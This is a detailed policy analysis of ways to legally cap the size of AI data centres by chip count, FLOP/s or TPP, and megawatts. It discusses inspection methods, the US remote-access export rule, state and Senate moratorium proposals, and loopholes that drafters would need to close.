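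The regulator then compares the serial numbers with production and sales records, which requires access to the books of chip makers, server assemblers and distributors. This could work well for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each chip from manufacture through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored site. Such a system is feasible because the industry is so concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the advanced packaging, and only three firms make HBM. A packaging plant is a natural place to open a chip's record because separate dies are joined into one product there. But a registry that covered only TSMC and the HBM makers would miss the Groq 3, which Samsung manufactures and which has no HBM.

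Existing chips are harder to trace. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report known owners for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. These figures should be labelled as H100-equivalents, not chips, because Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. About 78% of computing capacity therefore has a known owner, but the share of physical chips could be higher or lower.

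Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.4 million to smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, laboratories and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Only about 113,000 Rubin packages would provide the same computing power at 8 bits.

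Epoch AI doesn't track even the 15.7 million individually. It uses financial reports and analysts' estimates to divide the makers' sales among buyers, and it doesn't establish which country the chips are in, let alone which building. A regulator that could demand the order books would know far more, and it could start with a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the capacity at the end of 2025. It would still miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. That many chips would fill ten sites at a ceiling of 10,000 per site.

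Records show what an operator bought, and only a visit can show what is in the hall. Inspectors can count all of the 300 or so racks at a site with 10,000 H100s. Opening every server would take much longer, so they would open a random sample. The sample has to include machines that the operator declares to be free of accelerators, since those are an obvious hiding place. If a share f of the machines breaks the rule and inspectors open n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is about

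1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a site lists 1,000 servers as storage or ordinary computing, but 50 of them secretly hold eight accelerators each, 400 in all. Opening 59 servers at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If only ten servers hold hidden accelerators, 80 in all, inspectors need to open about 260 for the same chance. They can therefore find a large violation quickly, while a small one takes much more work to find but matters much less. Inspectors need permission to take servers out of service and entry to every room, since a sample can't reveal accelerators in a room they never enter. They also have to read the serial numbers from the hardware itself, because the operator controls the software that would otherwise report them.

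A chip count is correct only on the day of the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using cameras after the count, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. With a cap on each site, the greater concern is chips coming in, so the cameras need to cover loading bays and every other entrance. Seals on server cases and on the store of spares can show whether anyone has opened them. Repairs will break some of these seals, so each repair needs a record of the chips removed and installed. This monitoring requires permanent equipment inside the site and regular visits to maintain it. It can miss chips that arrived before the cameras were installed or came through an undeclared entrance.

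Future chips may allow inspectors to verify their location without a visit. Servers around the world would send signals to a chip and measure how long it took to respond, which limits how far the chip can be from each server. Each chip would sign its responses with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use another device to respond in the chip's place. The method therefore needs better protection against tampering than current chips have, whereas physical inspections could begin immediately.

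None of these checks covers a site that the operator never declared. For that, inspectors need the right to make challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to places they choose. They also need a reason to choose a place, such as a gap in the sales records, a building permit or a tip from an employee. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to introduce now, but say their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An operator may move chips between the notice and the visit, which is easier with a few servers than with several hundred racks. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a state refuses entry, other parties could presume a violation, as they can under nuclear agreements, and that the treaty could make the refusal itself a breach.

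## Capping total FLOP/s

A cap on total FLOP/s weights every accelerator by its speed, so one fast chip uses as much of the allowance as several slow ones. The total for a site is a sum over the models of chip inside it:

S = N₁P₁ + N₂P₂ + N₃P₃ + …

N₁ is the number of chips of one model, and P₁ is the rated speed of each. The other terms are defined the same way for the other models. For example, a site might have 4,000 H100s, 2,000 GB200 GPUs and 1,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. At 8-bit precision, the H100s contribute 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the GB200s 1.0 × 10¹⁹ and the Trainium2s 1.3 × 10¹⁸. The total is 1.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 9,700 H100-equivalents.

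Under a ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents, this operator could add only 32 Rubins. If the operator replaced the 1,000 Trainium2s with Rubins, the site would still have 7,000 accelerators but would reach 17,900 H100-equivalents.

The sum is easy to calculate once every P has a value. Most of the work in drafting the law is specifying which of a chip's several ratings to use as P.

### Precision and sparsity

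NVIDIA's Rubin shows how much a chip's FLOP/s rating depends on precision. NVIDIA gives it two ratings at 4 bits, a lower one for training and a higher one for inference. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic units, so the table compares Rubin's 4-bit ratings with the H100's 8-bit speed, its fastest for such work.

| Precision | Rubin's rated speed (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents by speed | Rubin's speed × bit length | H100-equivalents by TPP |
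|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4,000 | 4.0 | 64,000 | 4.0 |
| 8 bits | 17,500 | 8.8 | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| 4 bits, training | 35,000 | 17.7 | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| 4 bits, inference | 50,000 | 25.3 | 200,000 | 12.6 |

One Rubin can therefore count as 4 to 25 H100s. A cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would allow about 2,500 Rubins at 16 bits, 1,100 at 8 bits, or 400 at 4 bits with the inference rating.

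TPP removes much of this spread because it multiplies speed by bit length, which cancels the gain when a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. But Rubin's speed more than quadruples between 16 and 8 bits, because NVIDIA designed the chip mainly for low-precision work. TPP therefore takes the highest product across bit lengths, which is 140,000 or 200,000 depending on which 4-bit rating applies, so the possible answers differ by a factor of 1.4 instead of 6.

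Taking the highest product overstates the computing power available to anyone who works in 16 bits. For a developer training in 16 bits, each Rubin does the work of four H100s but counts toward the cap as nearly nine. Overstating is still the safer error for a cap. If the law counted only 16-bit speed, chip makers could shrink the 16-bit units and give the space to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and developers are already moving training to lower precision.

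A law also needs an explicit rule for sparsity, which doubles many advertised ratings. If it used "the maker's highest advertised speed", a GB200 would count as more than two TPUv7s, although it is only about 9% faster without sparsity. NVIDIA advertises sparse ratings for the GB200, about 10,000 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, while Google's 4,600 trillion for the TPUv7 involves no sparsity. A law should use ratings without sparsity for every maker, as TPP does.

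Rubin makes even this rule hard to apply. Its 50,000 trillion rating relies on a hardware feature that NVIDIA calls adaptive compression. If a regulator treats that feature as a kind of sparsity, the lower rating applies and Rubin's TPP is 140,000 instead of 200,000. Makers will keep inventing such features, so the regulator should publish one official figure for each model rather than let operators choose one from a data sheet.

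The legal text should also refer to "operations", not only floating-point operations. Some AI chips do much of their work in integers, and a strict FLOP/s limit would not count that work. TPP counts both integer and floating-point operations.

### Rated speed or achieved speed

Achieved speed is closer than rated speed to what a government cares about, because it determines how quickly a developer can train a model. But it depends on the software, the model, the network and the skill of the engineers. Well-optimised workloads typically reach 35–50% of rated speed, and poorly optimised ones 10–20%. An operator could therefore pass an inspection by running badly written code, then install better code the next morning without changing any chips.

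Rated speed is the better basis for a legal limit because it stays the same until the hardware changes. An operator can still get more computation from the same chips by raising utilisation, so the drafter should derive the ceiling from the highest likely utilisation.

Chips that are switched off or run slowly to save power should count at their full rated speed, because someone can switch them on or speed them up in minutes. Switched-off chips should have the same narrow exceptions for sealed spares and upgrades as in a chip count.

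### The American threshold of 12 million TPP

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has had a rule that adds up the computing performance of chips in a data centre and uses the total to trigger a licensing requirement. The rule doesn't limit how large any site may grow. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and the main provision is 15 CFR 744.24.

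The rule closes a gap in earlier export controls. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but they could rent them in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau held that cloud computing fell outside the export rules. The new rule keeps much of that position and controls the chips according to whom the data centre will serve.

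An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The data centre can be in any country the chips are exported to. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of each integrated circuit, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes US trade regulations.

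Each H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so it takes 758 of them to cross the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* used nearly the same conversion for an earlier rule, since rescinded, equating 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. With newer chips, it takes far fewer to reach 12,000,000 TPP.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within 12,000,000 TPP | Complete servers or racks |
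|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 757 | 94 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 (each GPU) | about 40,000 | about 300 | 4 racks of 72 |
| Rubin, lower 4-bit rating | 140,000 | 85 | 1 rack of 72 |
| Rubin, higher 4-bit rating | 200,000 | 60 | None |

A single Rubin rack therefore falls above or below the threshold depending on how the bureau treats adaptive compression. Its TPP is 10.1 million under one rating and 14.4 million under the other.

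At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That lies between the two triggers discussed earlier, 10¹⁷ in *A Narrow Path* and 10¹⁸ in Aguirre's essay. A customer with that much computing power would need about 13 months at 40% utilisation for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or half that time at 8 bits. H100s with this much computing power need about 1 MW of IT power, far too little for anyone to recognise the facility from a satellite.

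The threshold applies only to the computing power that the listed companies can use. A site with 100,000 H100s needs no licence under this provision if all its customers are French, while one with 1,000 does if it rents all of them to a company in Beijing. A drafter can borrow the unit and the arithmetic for a size cap, but would have to choose the number separately, since this one applies to certain companies' access rather than to a facility's total computing power.

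#### Linked data centres

Renters could stay under the threshold by renting a little in many places, so the rule also applies when access exceeds 12,000,000 TPP across "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

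Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of four sites in Malaysia. Each site provides 4.75 million TPP, well under the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 19 million and the rule applies.

This resembles the network test for a site boundary, with no limit on distance. Large cloud companies routinely balance work and copy data between sites, so much of a company's network in a region could count as one facility. Morrison Foerster's description gives no minimum link speed that would separate a shared training cluster from an ordinary backup arrangement. It also lists three functions joined by "and", so an operator could argue that sites that share workloads but don't replicate data aren't linked.

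Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Some companies may respond by changing their software and contracts without moving any chips.

The explanatory text is also unclear about whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all listed customers together, because it refers in one place to computing power supplied to "companies" and in another to power supplied to "an entity". Ten customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold together, but none would exceed it alone. A law that counts access by customer should settle this in its first paragraph. It should also specify whether a customer who rents 1,500 chips for half of each month is counted at the peak or at the average.

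#### Later changes and early criticism

The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving listed companies above the threshold after it has bought its chips. The owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must then obtain a licence. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop.

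That exemption is hard for inspectors to verify because a cluster has the same TPP whether it recommends shoes or trains a language model. The regulator has to learn what the customer is doing, which is much harder than counting chips. The rule relies on data centres and exporters to investigate their customers.

Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for industry to raise, and calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

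Another criticism of the rule, made in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Chips that never leave the country require no export licence. The rule has this gap because it is based on export law, so a domestic cap on site size wouldn't have it.

The rule may also change where companies train and run their models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings, Chinese laboratories may move training home and run their finished models overseas. That split would make sense under any per-site threshold, because an operator can spread copies of a finished model over many unlinked data centres, each below 12,000,000 TPP, but would find a large training run much harder to divide. According to the same summary, $12.58 billion of AI cloud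 business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule.

### Memory and the H20

Running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and NVIDIA's H20 is the clearest example. NVIDIA designed the chip for the Chinese market, cutting its arithmetic performance to stay within US limits but keeping the memory. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, one of the thresholds that BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set for individual chips.

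| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed at 8 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,840 | 2,368 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 70 GB, this takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token, which take the H100 0.07 milliseconds and the H20 0.47. Both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading memory, and the H20 produces about 57 tokens a second while the H100 produces about 48, even though the H20 has less than a sixth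 of the H100's rated FLOP/s.

Operators avoid much of this waiting by answering many users at once, because a single reading of the parameters then serves them all. In this simplified case, the H100 catches up with the H20 at about 44 simultaneous answers. At around 300, it is nearly seven times as fast, which is the ratio of the two chips' TPP. Real systems must also store and read the text of each conversation. The model takes up 70 GB, leaving 10 GB for conversations on the H100 and 26 GB on the H20, so long conversations favour the H20 again.

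A site cap of 158.4 million TPP would allow 10,000 H100s or about 66,900 H20s. The H20s would have the same total rated speed as the H100s but eight times their total memory capacity and bandwidth. A FLOP/s cap alone would therefore be a poor way to limit how many copies of a model can run at a site.

A January 2026 US export rule pairs a TPP limit of 21,000 with a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A site cap could add a memory limit in the same way.

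### Chips that don't work alike

FLOP/s is even less informative for comparing chips whose designs differ more than those of the H100 and H20, which belong to the same family. The Groq chip that NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin can read its built-in memory at 150 TB/s, about 45 times the H100's rate, but that memory holds very little data. The chip's rated FLOP/s gives almost no indication of how fast a model running on it will respond, and no indication of how many chips the model will need.

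FuriosaAI, a Korean chip company, builds its processor around tensor contractions, a more general operation than the matrix multiplication that GPUs perform. This can change how much data the chip has to move for the same arithmetic. Taalas builds a particular model directly into the silicon. Such a chip may run that model very fast, but it can't train a new one, so counting its operations toward a limit on training would make little sense.

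A regulator could rate unusual chips by testing them on real AI workloads instead of using their peak FLOP/s. This would be workable for a handful of designs. If such chips made up half the market, however, the regulator would in effect be running a benchmark and would face a long argument over which models to include. The cap would then lose the simplicity that made FLOP/s attractive.

### Under-rating and firmware limits

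Chip makers now have a strong incentive to advertise high speeds. A cap would give them an incentive to understate speeds instead, because customers would pay more for a chip that did a lot of work but used little of their allowance. This incentive would be strongest for companies such as Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres. They don't need to advertise high speeds to attract buyers, and few outsiders can test their hardware.

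A chip's rated speed is the number of operations it can do per tick of its clock, the signal that sets their pace, multiplied by the number of ticks per second. An H100 has 132 active processing blocks, and each can do 4,096 16-bit operations per tick. At 1.83 billion ticks per second, that makes 989 trillion FLOP/s. A maker could lower the rating to about 650 trillion FLOP/s by setting the clock to 1.2 billion ticks per second, without physically changing the chip.

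A setting of this kind usually sits in firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, and whoever controls the firmware can raise the clock again. Such limits can also fail by accident. In February 2021, NVIDIA released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA said the limiter relied on a secure exchange between the driver, the firmware and the chip. Within weeks, the company accidentally published a developer driver that disabled the limiter.

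Physical changes are more reliable. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and NVIDIA permanently disables 12 of them, partly so that it can sell chips with small manufacturing defects. A regulator can reasonably leave out of its count any blocks that nobody can reactivate. It should count everything else at the highest clock speed the hardware can sustain with any firmware, whatever the settings at delivery. This requires the design documents, because a data sheet lists only the resulting performance.

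### Checking a declared total

Inspectors cannot determine a facility's FLOP/s from outside. Cooling equipment and power lines hint at how much electricity it uses, but the same amount of electricity can support very different FLOP/s depending on the chips. Enforcing a FLOP/s cap therefore requires the inspection already described for a chip count, plus a step that assigns each chip its official rating.

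That step makes it important to identify every model correctly. A GB200 rack and a Vera Rubin rack both hold 72 GPUs, but at 8 bits the Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast. An inspector who mistook one kind of rack for the other could still count the accelerators correctly but would get the site's capacity badly wrong. The serial-number checks used for a chip count should prevent this mistake.

Inspectors can test the ratings by running a benchmark. The simplest one times the multiplication of two large tables of numbers. If each table has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, this takes about 8.8 trillion operations, so a chip that finishes in 12 milliseconds has run at about 733 trillion FLOP/s. Inspectors should repeat the test at every precision the chip supports.

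If the operator declared 600 trillion FLOP/s, a measurement of 733 trillion proves that the declaration is too low, because no chip can exceed its maximum. A measurement of 500 trillion proves very little, because the chip may be slow, or the operator may have lowered its clock, restricted its power or supplied poor software. Inspectors should therefore bring their own test program, install firmware they have checked, and control the clock and power settings themselves. As with a chip count, testing a random sample of servers is enough.

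A laboratory can do this more thoroughly. The regulator could take a few chips of each model from the production line, test them without any limits and publish the result as the official rating. Site inspectors would then only need to confirm that the chips in the hall are the same model. The January 2026 export rule (Federal Register, 2026) is a precedent for independent testing, since it requires a third-party laboratory to test shipments before they go to China.

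Testing can't eliminate every dispute. A chipmaker may release new software that makes an existing chip faster at real work, or find a way to use a feature that the regulator had ignored. But the regulator would need to examine perhaps a few dozen chip models, and it could apply its findings on each model to every site that uses it.

### Why FLOP/s still suits a limit on training

The case for capping FLOP/s is strongest when the aim is to limit training runs, because the cap directly limits rated speed, one of the factors in a run's total compute. A chip count doesn't account for the speed of each chip, and megawatts don't account for how much arithmetic a chip does per unit of energy. Network bandwidth mainly influences utilisation, because it affects how well the chips work together.

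Utilisation is also the main uncertainty under a FLOP/s cap. A competent developer at 50% utilisation gets about 1.4 times as much computation from the same cap as one at 35%. This error is modest compared with the changes between chip generations, at least once the law specifies the numerical precision at which FLOP/s are counted.

The H20 example supports this reply as well as the objection. During training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's parameters from memory, so its speed is usually limited by arithmetic, and spare memory bandwidth helps little. A developer would need about seven H20s to replace one H100 for training, which is roughly the ratio of their TPPs. TPP is therefore about right for the H20 in a large pretraining run, although it is misleading when the chip serves a few users at a time.

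The reply gets weaker as training includes more inference. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate millions of long answers before the developer uses them to update its parameters, and memory can limit that stage just as it limits running a chatbot. A site full of H20s could therefore contribute more to a new model than its FLOP/s would suggest. How much more depends on the share of the training run spent generating answers, which inspectors can't determine from the hardware.

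## Capping power draw in megawatts

Utilities and planning authorities already measure data centres in megawatts. A utility has to know how much power a large customer will use before building the connection, and an operator has to describe its generators and cooling equipment when it applies for permits. A cap in megawatts can use those records and doesn't need an official rating for every chip. Its main weakness is that electricity is only an input to computing, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt.

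### What a megawatt limit can refer to

A limit of "20 megawatts" could mean five things. Contracted grid capacity is the most power the utility has agreed to supply. Rated capacity is the most the installed equipment could draw. Peak load is the highest draw a meter has recorded, and average load is the energy used in a period divided by the period's length. These four normally cover the whole facility, but a limit could also apply to IT power alone.

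Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20–50% higher than IT power. The 96 sites in its database have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a difference of 30%. The figures in the table are for a 20 MW limit and are based on the full 20–50% range, Epoch AI's estimate that average power use is 60–80% of capacity, and an assumed IT power of about 1.42 kW per H100.

| What the 20 MW refers to | IT power allowed | H100s allowed |
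|---|---|---|
| IT power | 20 MW | 14,100 |
| Rated capacity of the facility | 13.3–16.7 MW | 9,400–11,700 |
| Peak load of the facility | The same, or more if the operator never runs everything at once | At least 9,400 |
| Average load of the facility | 16.7–27.8 MW | 11,700–19,600 |
| Grid contract | No fixed limit if the site also generates power | No fixed limit |

The same megawatt cap can therefore allow twice as many chips under one definition as under another. Singapore's proposed licensing triggers use IT power, while most of the American measures described below use the load or capacity of the whole facility, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

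A grid contract is a poor guide to a facility's size even without on-site generation. Operators often reserve power for years of growth, and some of the projects they reserve it for never go ahead. In May 2026, data centres in New York's connection queue had requested nearly 12 GW, more than 8 GW of it in 2025. Some of this load may never appear, according to the state's executive order on data centres.

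A cap on average load must state the period over which load is averaged. If a law limits average load to 20 MW in each calendar year, an operator could shut a site down from January to June, run it at 40 MW from July until the following June, and then shut it down for the rest of that year. Both years would average 20 MW, but the operator would have completed a twelve-month training run at twice the intended power. A rolling twelve-month average would prevent this, and a limit on peak load would prevent it more simply.

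Drafters also confuse power with energy. Megawatts measure how fast a site uses energy, and megawatt-hours measure how much it uses in total. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution, quoted in Dayton Daily News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*, would apply above an "aggregate monthly demand or peak load" of 25 MW. A monthly total would be in megawatt-hours, and a site that draws a steady 25 MW uses about 18,250 of them in a month. The phrase probably means the month's highest demand, added up across all the site's meters, but a court would have to decide.

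### American thresholds in megawatts

Of the five American measures in the table below, only New York's executive order is in force. According to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, the order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more while officials write new standards. Because "can consume" covers capacity as well as actual use, an operator can't avoid the pause by promising to run a 60 MW site at 45 MW.

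New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2026. On 2 December, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was on its way to the governor. *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (DLA Piper, 2026) lists three thresholds in the bill, all based on peak demand or load. A facility counts as a data centre from 1 MW, some energy and labour duties begin at 5 MW, and a "large data center" starts at 20 MW.

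Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium on permits for data centres with a load of 20 MW or more (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), and the legislature failed to override the veto (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). Ohio's proposed constitutional amendment comes closest to a real ceiling, because it would ban new data centres above 25 MW with no end date. Its organisers missed the 2026 ballot and now hope to get it on the ballot in 2027 (Henry, *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*).

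| Measure | Threshold | Kind of limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW, consumed or possible | Trigger for a pause in state permits | In force |
| New York bill A11560 | 20 MW of peak demand for a large site | Trigger for a one-year permit moratorium | Passed, awaiting the governor |
| Maine LD 307 | 20 MW of load | Trigger for a permit moratorium until November 2027 | Vetoed |
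| Ohio amendment | Above 25 MW, monthly demand or peak load | Ceiling on new sites | Collecting signatures |
| US Senate bill S. 4214 | Above 20 MW, rated capacity or peak load | Trigger for a construction moratorium | Not law |

New York's two thresholds reflect concerns about electricity costs, water and neighbours. State assembly member Kelles defends the bill's lower threshold in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, arguing that sites under 50 MW can still have significant economic and environmental effects. A drafter who wants to limit AI training can borrow the legal definitions from these measures, but has to work out the threshold separately.

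### The Senate's 20 MW moratorium bill

The most detailed definition is in U.S. Senate bill S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers' interests and the local effects of data centres, and expressly ended the moratorium. Existing sites of any size could keep running. PBS judged the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber.

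The bill classes a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it develops or operates AI models "at scale". The second is that it has more than 20 MW of rated capacity or peak load, and also has dense racks or liquid cooling. For both tests, the law first defines which buildings to count together.

#### Power and hardware

The bill covers a site if either its rated capacity or its peak load exceeds 20 MW. A 30 MW site that has never drawn more than 18 MW would count because of its capacity, and a site whose operator understated its capacity would count once its measured load passed 20 MW. The text doesn't mention IT power, and the 20 MW most naturally covers the whole facility. On that reading, the threshold corresponds to roughly 9,400 to 11,700 H100s, close to the ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*. The bill's findings quote many warnings about AI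 but don't explain the choice of 20 MW.

The hardware test is meant to exclude ordinary data centres. A site meets it if it is designed or equipped to deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack, or to cool individual components by bringing liquid to them or submerging them. A large site that hosts websites and company records would usually fall outside the definition, since its racks commonly draw about 10 kW, while a site with NVIDIA's NVL72 racks would fall well inside it.

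An operator could avoid the cap by using older AI servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, so two in one rack slightly exceed the per-rack limit, but one is far below it. The operator could build an air-cooled hall that supplied no more than 15 kW to each rack and put a single server in each. A site with 10,000 H100s would then need 1,250 racks instead of a little over 300. The hall would need much more floor space, and the 50-metre limit on NVIDIA's network cables would make it difficult to lay out, but it would not meet the hardware test for the cap, whatever its total power.

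The words "designed or equipped" let officials apply the test before any chips arrive. A Senate summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the test more loosely, as covering sites that "use" high-performance racks or liquid cooling. Under that wording, an owner could argue that an empty hall with liquid-cooling pipes installed wasn't yet an AI data centre.

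#### Use "at scale"

The use test would cover the hall with one server per rack, sites below 20 MW, and sites with unusual hardware, but the bill gives no number for "at scale". If a court adopted Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of chips working for months, a site with 5,000 H100s would count, although it would probably draw less than 10 MW. A stricter court might include a university with a few hundred chips.

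Enforcing this test also requires information about what the site's customers are doing. Inspectors can measure 20 MW with a meter and identify liquid cooling from the pipes, but they can't determine from either whether someone is developing an AI model. The two tests complement each other fairly well, because owners of large sites can easily tell whether they meet the power test, and the use test makes it risky to design a site to avoid it.

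#### Adjoining sites and common control

To stop an operator from dividing a large site into small ones, the bill adds up everything on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" if the same entity owns or operates it, or if the owners or operators are under common control. The number of occupants doesn't matter, so a landlord with a 30 MW building can't avoid the threshold by renting it to ten tenants who use 3 MW each.

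Both conditions have to hold. The three neighbouring halls in the earlier example, with 8 MW of IT power each, would count as three separate sites if unrelated companies operated them, even with a fibre link between them. If one AI developer operated all three, they would count as a single 24 MW site. "Otherwise connected" is undefined, so it could mean a private road, a shared power line or any network cable. If a cable is enough, a company's sites on opposite sides of the country could count as one.

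#### Upgrades and reports

The moratorium also covers upgrades, so an owner might be unable to replace old chips with faster ones on the same power supply, which an ordinary megawatt cap would allow. The bill doesn't specify whether routine replacement counts as an upgrade. The moratorium would also stop projects already under construction, whereas New York's bill exempts those that have started by its effective date.

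The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each site's energy and water use, heat output and other effects. Nearly all the electricity a site uses turns into heat, so a large gap between reported energy use and heat output would suggest an error. But the reports wouldn't prove that a site was below the 20 MW threshold, because a quarterly total doesn't show peak draw. A site that peaks at 25 MW and averages 17.5 MW uses about 38,000 megawatt-hours in a quarter, less than the 44,000 that a steady 20 MW would use. To find a site's peak draw, the Secretary could use the bill's powers to issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites.

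### Ways to stay under a power limit

An operator who faces a limit on grid supply can generate the rest of its power on site. A facility that needs 24 MW could take 19 MW from the grid and 5 MW from gas turbines, and its utility bill would show less than 20 MW. On-site generation is common enough that it wouldn't look suspicious. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, for example, has both gas turbines and substations. Batteries can also hide a peak from the utility by charging when demand is low and discharging when it is high. The law should therefore limit the site's total consumption from all sources.

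Building in phases is another ordinary practice that can defeat a threshold. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site there has 237 MW of IT power and projects 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, with more than four times the computing capacity because of newer chips. A developer in New York could apply for 45 MW now and another 45 MW in two years. The order covers expansions as well as new construction, and it adds up facilities on the same or contiguous sites, so officials could stop the second phase if the order were still in force, but not the first. Phasing matters less under a ceiling, because the limit stays in place and the second phase would break it. Under a temporary moratorium, officials have to look at the whole plan from the start, including the land, the substation's size and the power the developer has asked the utility to reserve.

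Any threshold also encourages operators to build just below it. A site drawing 49 MW of facility power, which New York's pause wouldn't cover, could hold between 23,000 and 29,000 H100s, depending on how much power goes to cooling. If more efficient cooling cuts facility power from 1.5 to 1.2 times IT power, the same limit leaves room for 25% more computing equipment. Governments usually want that kind of saving for environmental reasons, so a facility-power cap will always allow some growth in computing capacity this way. A cap on IT power wouldn't, but it would give operators no reason to cool more efficiently.

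Another problem with limiting peak load is that software can control how much power chips draw. An operator could install servers for a 28 MW site and set them to draw no more than 20 MW in total. Reducing a chip's power usually reduces its speed by a smaller proportion, so the site would do more computing than one with 20 MW of servers at full speed. The operator could also return the servers to full power within minutes. The Senate bill deals with both problems by counting rated capacity as well as peak load.

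Finally, an operator can describe an AI site as something else. New York's order exempts facilities "primarily used" for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It lists quantum computing and biomedicine as examples of research but doesn't limit the exemption to them, so an AI company could argue that its training cluster is a research facility. The Ohio amendment covers only buildings used "primarily or exclusively" for digital information services. A 40 MW AI hall inside a 100 MW steelworks might fall outside the amendment because most of the complex makes steel.

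New York's environment department may require any applicant to state in writing whether a project involves a data centre, even if the project is described as a warehouse. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, think this provision is what chiefly extends the order's reach. It is only a partial solution, because it relies on an honest answer and covers only applicants who need a state permit. The order doesn't affect local permits. A better rule would apply the limit to computing equipment wherever it is, whatever the building's main purpose.

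### Meters and utility records

Inspectors with access to the site can measure power more easily than chips or FLOP/s. They need a sealed meter on every grid connection and generator. If the law limits IT power, they also need meters on the circuits that feed the server halls. Recording the average power for each 15-minute interval gives them the peak and the long-run average, and nobody has to open a server or learn what it is doing.

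Comparing the meters can also reveal an error, because facility power should be about 1.2 to 1.5 times IT power. If a site reports 20 MW of IT power but the connections and generators together supply 40 MW, the ratio is 2, and inspectors should look for a hall that isn't on the list.

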